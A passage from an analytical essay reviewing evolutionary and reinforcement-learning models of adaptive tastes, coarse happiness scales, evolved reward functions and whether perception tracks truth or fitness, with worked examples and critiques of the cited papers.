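The model also offers an explanation for some findings about fear in monkeys. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learn it by watching another monkey act afraid, and it is much harder to teach them to fear flowers in this way. In the model, an individual with precise inherited information changes its behaviour only slightly in response to local facts. If it does change, the local evidence must have been strong, so others should pay attention. This explanation fits the findings only loosely, because if selection has supplied precise information that snakes are dangerous, we might expect a monkey to fear them somewhat even without seeing another monkey do so.

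### Tastes that correct bad inferences

The individual in Rayo and Robson's model reasons perfectly from the local fact, but the one in Samuelson and Swinkels's model does not. For example, an animal finds food guarded by a rival. It will survive to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it leaves. It gets a clue about each probability but has to interpret both by the same rule, so it can't give less weight to the clue that is usually wrong.

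In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the animal's clue about q is a random number between 0 and 1. The best rule is to eat whenever p is above 1/3, but an animal that values only survival eats whenever p is above the clue. Selection can't correct the clue, but it can add a pleasure in eating. On a scale where survival is worth 1, the best value for this pleasure is 1/3.

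| | Survives to reproduce | Wrongly leaves the food | Wrongly eats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values survival only | 50.0% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Also enjoys eating | 52.5% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Best possible rule | 55.6% | 0% | 0% |

The pleasure helps, but it recovers less than half of what the animal was losing, and it triples the number of times the animal eats when it should leave. The main difference between the two models is that Rayo and Robson's individual ends up taking the best action given all the information, while Samuelson and Swinkels's animal has a bias towards eating that helps on average but is wrong in many cases.

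Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best taste corrects the animal's errors when it is undecided, because a slightly stronger taste changes only close decisions. Suppose that when the animal estimates the advantage of eating as d, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5d. The best taste then adds 0.2 in favour of eating, so that the animal is undecided at d = −0.2, where the true advantage averages zero. Without this taste, it would refuse food at d = −0.1, where eating has an average advantage of 0.05. The best taste favours eating even if the animal usually overrates it. If d is usually about 0.6, the true advantage is usually about 0.4, but the animal eats in those cases with or without the taste.

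An animal may misjudge some situations more than others, even when the same food is at stake. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, someone can hunt for a steak or eat one that is already on the table. Eating gives the same average chance of success in both cases, but the chance varies more for the hunt, so she is more likely to be right if she judges the hunt to be a bad idea than if she judges the same of the steak on the table. The best push towards eating is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak on the table. Selection could produce both pushes with a pleasure of 1/8 in eating steak and a displeasure of 1/4 in leaving a visible steak uneaten.

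That would explain why someone on a diet may avoid a steakhouse even if she is certain she would order the salad. Seeing the steak would make her enjoy the salad less. To an observer, it looks irrational to give something up to avoid an option that one would turn down anyway. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this kind of inner conflict can be useful and needn't be a leftover from an earlier environment.

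People tend to overestimate how satisfying their choices will be. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, similarly argue that this habit may be evolution's solution to a design problem in which present feelings depend on past experience.

### Can an agent learn from its own desires?

Rayo and Robson assume that the individual learns nothing about s from its own utility function. But a reflective person might learn something from hers. If she noticed her strong taste for fatty food and knew how selection worked, she could infer that fatty food had been good for her ancestors. Her desire would then be evidence about the world, whereas Wentworth and Lorell treat felt rewards as evidence of what a person values.

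This could make her decisions worse, because she might count the same information twice. In the foraging example, s = 2 and t = 1. The taste α is strongest at x = s, so a reflective forager can work out that s is 2. She then correctly estimates σ as 1, but she still has the taste. She adds the taste to her estimate and chooses an x of about 1.33, which gives her an expected fitness of 0.44. This is less than the 0.5 she would get without reflecting, but more than the 0.375 she would get without the taste. On average over all values of s and t, reflecting like this loses a little under half of the fitness that the taste gained.

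She could avoid the mistake by using the taste only as evidence. But the taste is part of what she wants, so she would have a reason to set it aside only if she cared solely about fitness. Selection could also have given reflective animals weaker tastes. In principle, an extremely faint taste would work if the animal could read s from it exactly, but that seems unlikely if feelings have limited precision.

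Samuelson and Swinkels doubt that our ancestors systematically drew conclusions from their own emotions, and their model leaves this out. But they recommend that people today do so. A pregnant woman who starts to dislike certain foods has some evidence that they are bad for the baby, and someone who feels uneasy about a business deal has probably learned something relevant, because judging whom to trust has long mattered for survival. The objection seems right about people who understand evolution, but it doesn't affect the explanation of why foxes want rabbits.

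Selection can also favor desires that are hard to argue away. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why many people fear snakes even after hearing that a swamp has none, while few people fear mushrooms. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp kills the traveller once in 1,000 times and is otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills twice in 1,000 times and otherwise makes the person very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but someone who survives it will stop eating that kind. Someone who wrongly believes that the swamp is safe learns nothing from crossing it, and after 1,000 crossings has a 63% chance of being dead. A fear that disappeared whenever she felt confident would therefore do little to protect her.

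### Old desires in a new environment

The desire for fatty food is useful only while fatty food is scarce. Suppose the forager's environment changes so that σ is no longer related to s, but she keeps the taste that suited s = 2. If t = 1, the best action is now 0.5 and she still chooses 1.0, so her expected fitness is 0 instead of 0.125. Her fitness averaged over all values of t is also 0, because the old taste does as much harm as her local information does good. An animal that wanted only offspring would average 1/4.

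Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of an urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter. They accept the implied point that starvation is bad, but think that people whose odds of starving differ from their ancestors' should resist the urge. They also point out that a person may understand what a desire was for and not share that aim. Someone can enjoy sex, for instance, without concluding that it must be good for her.

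Rayo and Robson cite falling fertility as incomes rise, and mention contraception as one of the largest changes in modern conditions. This fits their account, because people who want sex and comfort for their own sakes can now have both without children, whereas people who wanted only offspring would presumably have used their higher incomes to raise more. But the 2012 draft contains no data on this, and fewer births don't prove lower fitness. Rayo and Robson count offspring adjusted for quality, so parents might be having fewer children to invest more in each. The later version of the paper applies the model to the fall in fertility and presents biased choices in modern times as one of the model's testable implications.

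The example shows that the desires are adaptive only within a certain range of environments. Rayo and Robson claim only this, since their result is about hunter-gatherers. An inherited taste is useful if the facts it depends on change more slowly than selection can alter the taste. Samuelson and Swinkels contrast the risk of famine, which may return after generations of plenty, with the movements of herds, which an individual can observe for itself.

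### Reward functions that evolve

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that theories deriving an animal's rewards from set-points, such as a target body temperature, rely on evolution to explain their origin. Such evolution is hard to observe in real animals, but researchers have simulated it.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, filled a two-dimensional world with learning agents that gain energy by eating and lose it by moving or just staying alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each child inherits two numbers from its parent, its reward for eating and its reward for moving, with random mutations. It inherits none of its parent's skills, so it has to learn from scratch how to earn these rewards. A reward function spreads only if the agents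 that have it leave descendants, and nobody scores it directly.

Both rewards began near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was almost always positive in all five runs, and usually above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The reward for moving was slightly negative in three runs, as expected, since moving uses energy. In the other two it was strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya guess that enjoying movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, although it may waste energy later in life. This would resemble the bonus that helped Sorg's agents find hidden worms.

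False rewards can also survive because they do little harm. When Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food, which drains energy, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a smaller one than for normal food. When food was so plentiful that almost any agent could find it, the rewards hardly evolved. So a false goal isn't necessarily adaptive just because a population has it.

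*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators, along with inherited rewards for seeing predators and for seeing prey. An individual can't learn from being eaten, so inherited information should matter here. In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which the researchers interpret as fear. Fear was stronger when the predators had larger mouths and so could catch prey more easily. In the other two runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong attraction to other prey.

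In one run, one lineage of prey mostly stayed in groups, while another was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage eventually outnumbered the other. Prey with quite different goals can therefore survive in the same environment for a long time, so their survival doesn't show that either goal was the best possible.

The researchers also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. Prey usually need to keep 10 to 20 units to survive, so this was a serious loss, but they didn't evolve a fear of pitfalls. Someone made ill by a mushroom can learn to avoid it. An agent often survives its first pitfall too, but losing energy doesn't affect its reward, so the fall wouldn't teach it to stay away. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that fear evolved in the other experiments because the predators actively hunted.

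These simulations show that selection acting only on births and deaths can produce agents that want food. They don't test Rayo and Robson's explanation directly, because none of the agents could inherit a desire for offspring. A direct test would let that desire compete with a taste for food and vary how much each agent could learn about what food does for it.

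## Measuring satisfaction on a coarse scale

The animals in Rayo and Robson's model could feel any difference in value, however small. Real feelings are probably less precise. A diner may be sure she prefers the soup to the salad but not know whether she prefers the soup to the stew, even though one of the two would please her more. If an agent can tell apart only a few levels of value, its V has to be lossy. How much this harms the agent depends on which outcomes feel the same.

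Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares the problem to measuring an unknown voltage. If the meter's range is too high, the needle doesn't move, and if the range is too low, the needle jumps to the top of the dial. Getting a useful reading requires a rough idea of the voltage beforehand.

### Equal shares of the outcomes

In Robson's model, an agent chooses between two options whose values are independent draws from the same distribution. It has N thresholds, which divide the scale of value into N + 1 intervals, and it feels only which interval each option falls in. If the options fall in different intervals, the agent takes the better one. Otherwise, it picks at random and is wrong half the time.

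Let qᵢ be the probability that an outcome falls in interval i. Both options fall there with probability qᵢ², so the probability of a wrong choice is half the sum of all the qᵢ². Since the qᵢ add up to 1, their average is 1/(N + 1), and

Σqᵢ² = 1/(N + 1) + Σ(qᵢ − 1/(N + 1))².

The last sum is zero if every interval is equally likely and positive otherwise. The agent therefore makes the fewest mistakes if each interval contains the same share of the outcomes. A single threshold should be at the median, and nine should be at the deciles. The probability of a wrong choice is then 1/(2(N + 1)), or 25% with one threshold and 5% with nine.

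Suppose that 90% of outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the other 10% lie between 1 and 10, evenly spread within each range. An agent chooses between two options using nine evenly spaced thresholds, at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Both options fall below the first threshold in 81% of choices, so the agent has to guess. It chooses wrongly 40.6% of the time, not much better than the 50% it would get by always guessing. If the thresholds are instead at the deciles (1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1), the agent chooses wrongly only 5% of the time. However, it can no longer tell an outcome of 2 from an outcome of 9.

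### Small mistakes and large ones

Counting wrong choices treats every mistake as equally bad. But an agent loses only 0.01 by taking an option worth 0.50 over one worth 0.51, and loses 7 by taking one worth 2 over one worth 9. If U is the value the agent obtains, the thresholds should minimise the average loss.

*Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) applies this standard with fitness as the value. Netzer concludes that felt value should rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes do the most harm. When there are many thresholds, their density should be proportional to f^(2/3), where f is the probability density of outcomes. Placing thresholds at equal quantiles would make their density proportional to f itself, so Netzer's rule moves some thresholds from common outcomes to rare ones.

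A rough calculation shows where the power of 2/3 comes from. Two random values in an interval of width w differ by w/3 on average, so an agent that picks at random between them loses w/6 on average. Both options fall in the interval with probability (fw)², so the interval adds f²w³/6 to the average loss. With t thresholds per unit of value, w is 1/t, and the loss per unit of value is f²/(6t²). As t increases, this loss falls at a rate proportional to f²/t³. In the best arrangement, this rate is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving a threshold would reduce the total loss. So t³ is proportional to f², and t to f^(2/3).

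*Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) states that, for any number of thresholds, each should be at the average of the outcomes between its two neighbours. A single threshold should therefore be at the mean of all outcomes. In the example, the mean is 1 and the median is about 0.56. Moving the threshold from the median to the mean raises the share of wrong choices from 25% to 41% but lowers the average loss from 0.24 to 0.15.

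The next table compares three ways of placing nine thresholds. An agent that chose at random would get 1.0 on average, and one that could tell every value apart would get 1.6.

| Nine thresholds | Wrong choices | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 40.6% | 1.465 |
| At the deciles | 5.0% | 1.583 |
| Placed to minimise average loss | 6.0% | 1.596 |

In the last row, six thresholds are evenly spaced up to 0.86, and the other three are at 1.31, 4.21 and 7.10. A third of the thresholds are therefore above 1, although a tenth of the outcomes are.

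The deciles do nearly as well here, but they can do badly when a few outcomes are very large. Suppose the top tenth of outcomes were spread between 1 and 200. The agent with thresholds at the deciles would still choose wrongly only 5% of the time, but it would lose 0.33 on average. With thresholds at every multiple of 20 up to 180, it would lose 0.22.

### A scale that moves

The best thresholds depend on which outcomes the agent usually meets, so they should move when its circumstances change. Robson describes an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz on monkeys that preferred reward A to B and B to C. When the choice was between B and C, many neurons in one part of the brain were more active at the signal for B. When it was between A and B, they were more active at the signal for A and responded to B as they had to C. Their activity depended on which of the two rewards on offer was better.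 In an older experiment, rats that had been running for a small reward suddenly got a large one. They then ran faster than if they had been getting the large one all along.

Robson, Whitehead and Robalino ask how thresholds could adjust without the agent knowing the distribution of outcomes. In their simplest rule, whenever an outcome falls between two neighbouring thresholds, both move one small step towards each other. Intervals that often contain outcomes shrink, and the others grow. The smaller the steps, the closer the thresholds settle to where every interval is equally likely to contain an outcome. Larger steps make the thresholds adjust faster but less precisely, so they suit an agent whose circumstances change often. To come close to Netzer's rule, each threshold can instead move with a probability equal to the square root of the gap between the two, on a scale where all outcomes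 lie between 0 and 1.

In one simulation, outcomes were first spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 20,000 rounds, the researchers changed the distribution so that half of the outcomes were above 0.87. The nine thresholds soon moved to the new deciles. An outcome of 0.5 fell from the middle of the scale to the bottom, because only about 3% of the new outcomes were worse.

This is a simple form of the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of happiness to return to its old level after circumstances improve. With thresholds at equal quantiles, the average outcome always feels like the middle of the scale, however good the outcomes are. Robson and colleagues therefore warn against judging a country's progress by its average happiness. If every income doubled, average felt value would rise at first but eventually return to its old level.

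Robson and colleagues also question whether people who overestimated Californians' life satisfaction would be wrong to move there. If U is the quality of a person's life by some other standard, she may be right to move, and her later reports only show that her scale has adjusted. They regard both the value she expects and the value she later feels as optimal for their circumstances, given that she can't make arbitrarily fine distinctions.

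A moving scale can still mislead an agent that compares different periods. Suppose the agent has one threshold that moves up a step after an outcome above it and down a step after one below it. If outcomes rise steadily by a fifth of a step per round, the threshold has to rise at the same rate, which requires 60% of outcomes to be above it and 40% below. The agent therefore feels that 60% of its outcomes are good. If outcomes fall at the same rate, it feels that only 40% are good, even if the falling outcomes are all higher than the rising ones.

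An agent that chose between the two sequences by average felt value could take the worse one. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, suggest that this helps explain why wages tend to rise with a worker's time at a firm. The usual explanation is that firms train workers and then pay them more to stay. But Robson and Robalino cite work by Frank and Hutchens showing that wages also rise for intercity bus drivers, who seem to have little room to improve over a long career. A preference for rising pay is a mistake in the model, where U depends only on the outcomes, but it needn't be one for real people, who may value progress itself.

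### One sharp step

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005, final version 2007), Rayo and Becker reach a more extreme result from different assumptions. Their agent might be a gatherer looking for fruit. She sees the state of the world, such as where the fruit and the dangers are, and then chooses an action, such as climbing a certain tree. The amount of fruit she gets, y, is the average for that action plus a random shock. The shock is most likely to be close to zero, and it has the same distribution whatever she does.

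The gatherer knows these probabilities and compares actions by how happy she expects the fruit to make her. Her happiness is V(y), and selection shapes V so that she collects as much fruit as possible. As in Rayo and Robson's model, selection is a metaphorical designer. It faces two limits:

- Happiness can't go below 0 or above 1, because a brain can produce only so much reward.
- The gatherer can't rank two actions if the difference in expected happiness is ε or less, so she picks at random among all the actions within ε of the best.

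Neither limit would do harm without the other. If happiness had no bounds, selection could magnify every difference until she noticed it. If she noticed every difference, any V that increased with the amount of fruit would lead her to the best action. With both limits, V can rise by only 1 in total, so if it is steep in one place, it must be flatter elsewhere.

The marginal action is the worst action that the gatherer still confuses with the best one. The best V must maximize the difference in expected happiness between these two actions. If another V made the difference larger, the difference would exceed ε, so the gatherer could rule out the marginal action and the range of actions she confuses would shrink.

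The difference in expected happiness is

∫ V(y) [f(y | best action) − f(y | marginal action)] dy,

where f is the probability density of y given the action. To make this as large as possible, V should be 1 wherever the term in brackets is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The two densities have the same shape with a single peak, but the one for the best action is further to the right, so they cross only once. V is therefore 0 below the crossing and 1 above it. As ε gets smaller, the marginal action gets closer to the best one, and the step approaches the average amount of fruit from the best action.

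Suppose the shock is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best action brings in 10 pieces of fruit on average, and ε is 0.05. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 pieces, the gatherer can't tell the best action from one that averages 9. If happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at about 9.94, she confuses the best action only with those that average more than about 9.87. She feels only two levels of happiness, but she can compare actions about eight times as finely, because a small improvement in the average makes her noticeably more likely to reach the step.

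The step should move with what a gatherer can expect to achieve. If the trees improve and the best action now averages 15, but her step is still near 10, she can't tell that action from one that averages 12, because both almost always make her happy. If the best action averages only 5, almost nothing makes her happy, and she again has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Rayo and Becker derive habituation and comparison with others from this. In their example, the best place for the step is the output the agent should expect given everything she knows. Her past harvests are evidence of what she can achieve, so a run of good years raises the step and she gets used to success. Other people's current harvests are also evidence. If theirs are large, it is probably a good season, and an ordinary harvest should disappoint her.

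Other people's past harvests, by contrast, lower the step. One interpretation is that if everyone did well last year, her own good harvest is weaker evidence of her skill, so she should expect less this year. The pain of seeing her neighbours permanently better off therefore fades as she gets used to their success.

The two-level scale is a limiting case, and people feel more than two degrees of happiness. Rayo and Becker say that the step between the two levels can stand for the steepest part of an S-shaped curve. They also suggest that habituation and comparison with others are innate, because both appear in young children and in every known culture. This evidence makes an evolutionary explanation more plausible, but doesn't show that theirs is right.

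### Agents that compare

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested in simulations whether expectations and comparisons help an agent learn. As in Singh and Sorg's experiments, they scored agents on one reward and let them learn from another. The agents used Q-learning and received the internal reward

w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the objective reward, which the researchers used to score the agent. Q is the agent's current estimate of the total future reward from the action it took, so the second term compares the reward with what the agent expected. The third term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. For each environment, the researchers searched for the best ρ and weights between 0 and 1.

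Each agent lived on a grid divided by walls. It scored 1 for being on the food square and −1 for being on a poison square, and some other squares were very hard to leave. One move in ten went wrong. The researchers used four versions:

- a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent could stay at the food once it got there
- a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent moved to a random square each time it reached the food
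- a 7 × 7 grid in which it could stay at the food, but the food changed places every 1,250 steps
- a 13 × 13 grid in which the agent moved to a random square each time it reached the food.

The table gives the average total objective reward of the best agent of each type.

| Environment | Lifetime in steps | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
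|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays, agent can stay | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves after eating | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes places | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid | 12,500 | below 103 | below 103 | 103 | 130 |

Dubey and colleagues use a row of four squares with food at the far end to explain why comparison helps. The agent's value estimates all start at zero. If the aspiration level is 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent soon values it less than the squares it hasn't tried. It therefore keeps moving until it finds the food. An agent that learns only from the objective reward gets 0 on every empty square and has no reason to go forward rather than back.

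This advantage doesn't come from a lossy or false goal. An agent rewarded only by comparison receives w₃(r − ρ), which is the objective reward rescaled and with a constant subtracted. Every lifetime in a given environment has the same number of steps, so the constant adds up to the same total whatever the agent does and doesn't change which behavior is best.

For a Q-learner, subtracting the constant ρ from every reward has exactly the same effect on learning as raising all of its initial estimates by ρ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The agent behaves as if its initial estimates assumed a reward of ρ on every step, and it explores because each empty square yields less than estimated. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that the agent with only the objective reward lacks an exploration bonus or optimistic initial estimates. Their results show that comparison can provide this kind of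 optimism, but not that it works better than other ways of exploring.

The expectation term changes the goal by making the agent more short-sighted. Once the agent's estimates settle, it ranks actions as if its discount factor were γ/(1 + w₂). If γ is 0.99 and w₂ is 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value instead of 90%.

This can help when the food moves. In the row of four squares, the estimated value of the food square settles at 100 for an agent with only the objective reward, 5 for one that compares, and about 1 for one that also has expectations. When the food disappears, the first agent is slow to give up on the old location. The other two soon start looking elsewhere, and the one with expectations is the quickest. Caring mostly about the near future does less harm when good places don't last.

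### When comparison does harm

An aspiration level has to suit the environment. If it is −0.1, an empty square gives a reward of 0.1, so the agent stays there and will probably never find the food. If it is too high, all the squares the agent visits get very low values, and the agent can learn to behave poorly. The best level was 0.9 for the agent that could stay at the food and 0.05 for the one that kept moving to random squares.

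Another problem in the large grid was that the agent with only comparison eventually visited squares next to the food more often than the food itself. Dubey and colleagues found an explanation in a simpler version, in which eating always sent the agent back to the start. The agent passed through the starting square so often that it gave that square a very low value, and it began avoiding the food so as not to be sent back. From the square beside the food, the agent took three steps to reach the food instead of one.

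Adding expectations prevented this, because when an agent expects a very low value, an objective reward of zero exceeds its expectation. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life worked at least as well. This suggests that an aspiration can help an agent at first but harm it later if it stays too high.

In another setting, where the options were very similar, the agents that compared performed no better and remained dissatisfied. Dubey and colleagues treat the internal reward as a simple measure of happiness and conclude that agents that compare are less happy but more successful. The conclusion about happiness seems weak, since subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the total by definition.

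### A better goal or a better use of the scale?

The model by Robson and colleagues doesn't show that losing detail is useful in itself. They say the agent makes mistakes only because its ability to tell values apart is limited. With thresholds at the deciles, it makes a mistake 5% of the time. With 99 well-placed thresholds, it would make one 0.5% of the time, and if it could tell every value apart, it would make none.

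A coarse scale can be better overall if finer detail burdens the agent. Suppose each threshold is as bad for the agent as a 0.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of a wrong choice. Nine thresholds are then the best number. More would improve the agent's choices, but not by enough to make up for the added burden.

With nine thresholds, even spacing preserves the distances between outcomes as well as possible, but in the first example it led to about eight times as many mistakes as the deciles did. The deciles exaggerate differences between common outcomes and hide differences between rare ones. This distortion is useful, but the comparison is between two lossy scales, since the agent can't have V = U.

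Rayo and Becker's result is stronger. In the fruit example, the even scale from 0 to 20 is almost a faithful copy of U, since multiplying U by a constant doesn't change how it ranks actions, and amounts outside that range hardly ever occur. The gatherer could have that scale, but she collects more fruit with the two-level one at the same ε, so the two-level scale is adaptive by the definition used here. It has this advantage because she can't optimise exactly, and the advantage shrinks as she gets better at optimising. If ε were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the even scale would let her distinguish actions whose averages differed by more than 0.02 pieces of fruit, and the two-level scale could improve on it very little.

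## Perception tuned to payoff

The gatherer in Rayo and Becker's model saw the trees clearly and lost detail only in how happy the fruit made her. An animal can also lose detail earlier, in what it perceives. A preprint of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Prakash, Stephens, Donald Hoffman and colleagues, challenges the common assumption among vision scientists that natural selection favours veridical perception, which may leave things out but represents the world accurately. Their "interface theory" compares the senses to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use their files but look nothing like what is on the disk.

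The winning strategy in the paper's theorem uses the true payoffs. So even if selection rewards animals for misperceiving the world, the theorem doesn't support the claim that selection also rewards them for misrepresenting their goals.

### Truth against fitness

In the theorem, an animal chooses between territories. Each territory has a state, such as how much water it holds, and the state determines the payoff in fitness. The animal sees only a label, such as a colour, and several states can produce the same label. It knows the payoff of every state, how common each state is and how likely each state is to produce each label, so it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state given the label.

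The Truth strategy finds the most probable state behind each label and chooses the territory whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The Fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could be behind each label, weighted by probability, and chooses the territory with the highest average.

In an example from the preprint, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3, and the animal has to choose between two labels, say red and green.

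| | Food A | Food B | Food C | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 20 | 4 | 3 | |
| Probability if the label is red | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Probability if the label is green | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

An animal using Truth takes red to mean food B and green to mean food C, so it chooses red and gets 5 on average. An animal using Fitness-only chooses green and gets 6.6, because green is more likely than red to be the rare and valuable food A.

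Fitness-only favours the label with the highest average payoff, so its choice can never have a lower average payoff than Truth's. To get an evolutionary result, Prakash and colleagues let animals with the two strategies compete in pairs, taking turns to pick a territory. A strategy takes over a very large population if it does better than its rival against both kinds of opponent. According to the theorem, across all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only meets this condition with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of labels. This lower bound is 1/3 for four labels and 0.8 for eleven, and it approaches 1 as n grows. It is uninformative for two or three labels, where it is negative or zero.

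The derivation in the preprint seems doubtful because it treats the two strategies' favourite labels as unrelated, so that they rarely coincide when there are many labels. They are related, because the most probable state also has the most weight in the average. If only one state could produce each label, the two strategies would always have the same favourite, and neither would have an advantage however many labels there were. The simpler result, that the favourite of Fitness-only is never worse, doesn't depend on this formula.

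Animals with either strategy know the payoffs exactly, so V = U for both, but they use their evidence about the world differently. Truth keeps only the most probable state of the world. An animal that kept all the probabilities would have a more accurate view of the world, and it would also choose green. So Fitness-only beats a crude summary of the evidence, as the earlier argument about faithful representations would lead us to expect. Prakash and colleagues mention that a Bayesian observer could use other estimates, such as the average state, but they chose the most probable state because it has the best chance of being the true one. They reject the idea that perception is inference about the objective world, but adopt it in the theorem to compare the strategies on equal terms.

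The animal doesn't need to know the payoffs exactly to choose well here. If it values foods B and C correctly, it will choose green as long as it values food A above 7, whether at 8 or at 200. The animal could even have evolved a preference for green without representing foods or payoffs at all. But that preference would become a mistake if the true payoff of food A fell from 20 to 5, since red would then average about 3.8 and green 3.6.

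### Losing the right detail

The theorem takes the labels as given and compares two ways of using them. The interface theory also claims that the labels that should evolve are those that group states by payoff. Suppose the amount of water at a site is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. An animal dies of thirst at 1 and drowns at 4, so the payoffs are 0, 6, 6 and 0. The animal has only two labels. It looks at two sites, whose amounts are independent, and picks the one with the better label, or either one if the labels are the same.

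If the animal's labels mean "low" (1 or 2) and "high" (3 or 4), each label is worth 3 on average, so the labels don't help it choose and it averages 3. If they mean "bad" (1 or 4) and "good" (2 or 3), it finds at least one good site in three out of four choices and averages 4.5.

The labels for bad and good lose detail about the world but not about the goal, because the amounts grouped under each label have the same payoff. The animal's V therefore isn't lossy by the definition used here. The labels for low and high do make V lossy, because the animal has to give amounts 1 and 2 the same value although their payoffs are 0 and 6. The animal with payoff-tuned labels does better because its V matches the payoffs more closely.

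Finding the right labels doesn't require exact payoffs, either. If selection had tuned the labels to payoffs of 1, 5, 7 and 0, the best pair would still be bad and good. Larger errors can lead to worse labels. With false payoffs of 0, 1, 10 and 0, the best two labels would separate amount 3 from everything else, and the animal would get 3.75 on average instead of 4.5.

Now suppose the payoff becomes the amount of water, perhaps because the animal has learned to store it and can use all it finds. The animal knows the payoff has changed but still has its old labels.

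| Labels | Average with payoffs 0, 6, 6, 0 | Average when the payoff is the amount |
|---|---|---|
| The same label for everything | 3 | 2.5 |
| Low and high | 3 | 3 |
| Bad and good | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| A different label for each amount | 4.5 | 3.125 |

The sites that used to be bad and the sites that used to be good now both hold 2.5 on average, so an animal that sees only those labels can only guess. The labels "low" and "high", which were useless before, are now almost as good as seeing every amount.

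A change like this doesn't always favour the more natural-looking labels. If the old payoffs still apply to more than a quarter of the animal's choices and the new ones apply to the rest, "bad" and "good" remain the better pair. An animal with four labels does at least as well as the others in both columns, so coarse perception helps only if finer perception is unavailable or has drawbacks.

### One way of seeing, many goals

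Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) used changes of this kind to argue against the interface theory in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Their example is a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. If that were all that mattered, the frog could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell them apart, and a frog that sees only how good a pool is for eggs will go hungry.

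The frog could avoid this problem if pools looked different to it when it was hungry. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception doesn't seem to work that way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Some studies found that goals or circumstances change what people see, such as a heavy backpack making hills look steeper. But in a later study, the effect vanished when the researchers gave participants another explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about perception is still controversial and present their conclusion as conditional on it.

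They tested the argument by letting the colour labels evolve. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that saw 11 amounts of a resource as red or green, with each colour assigned at random. Each agent made 100 choices, with 2 to 11 of the amounts on offer each time. For each choice, the simulation drew a payoff function from a fixed set, and the agent knew which one. The agent worked out which colour had the higher average payoff and took an amount of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs left more copies of themselves, and each colour in a copy had a 0.1% chance of switching.

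Berke and colleagues counted a labelling as veridical if a single cutoff separated the colours, such as red for amounts 1 to 5 and green for the rest. They left out payoff functions that only rose or only fell with the amount, because labels tuned to those would be veridical anyway. For each set size, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations each.

| Payoff functions in the set | Simulations in which the most common labelling was veridical |
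|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of all agents cut the scale as evenly as possible, after the fifth or sixth amount. With a single payoff function, the few veridical labellings tended to be lopsided, and they usually evolved when the highest payoffs were at one end of the scale.

The results support the argument, but only for agents with many goals. An animal with five uses for a resource would still usually evolve labels tuned to payoff. "Veridical" is also a weak term here, since an agent with two colours can't tell an amount of 1 from an amount of 5. The payoffs also followed smooth curves, so neighbouring amounts tended to have similar payoffs. If the payoffs of the 11 amounts had been unrelated, a labelling that separated odd amounts from even ones would have done as well on average as one that separated low from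 high. Payoffs in nature often vary smoothly, which makes the result more plausible for real animals. The result also resembles the finding by Richens and colleagues that agents competent at many goals must have an accurate model of their world.

Prakash and colleagues reply to the objection that payoffs change by arguing that both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage. This is correct about the theorem, in which both strategies use the same labels and recalculate with the current payoffs. It doesn't answer Berke and colleagues, because the labels in their simulations have to serve all the payoff functions at once. Hoffman and Singh wrote in 2012 that they saw no principled reason why more payoff functions would make perception veridical, but that the question would remain open until someone built detailed models. Berke and colleagues'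 simulations are such models, and their results went against Hoffman and Singh's guess.

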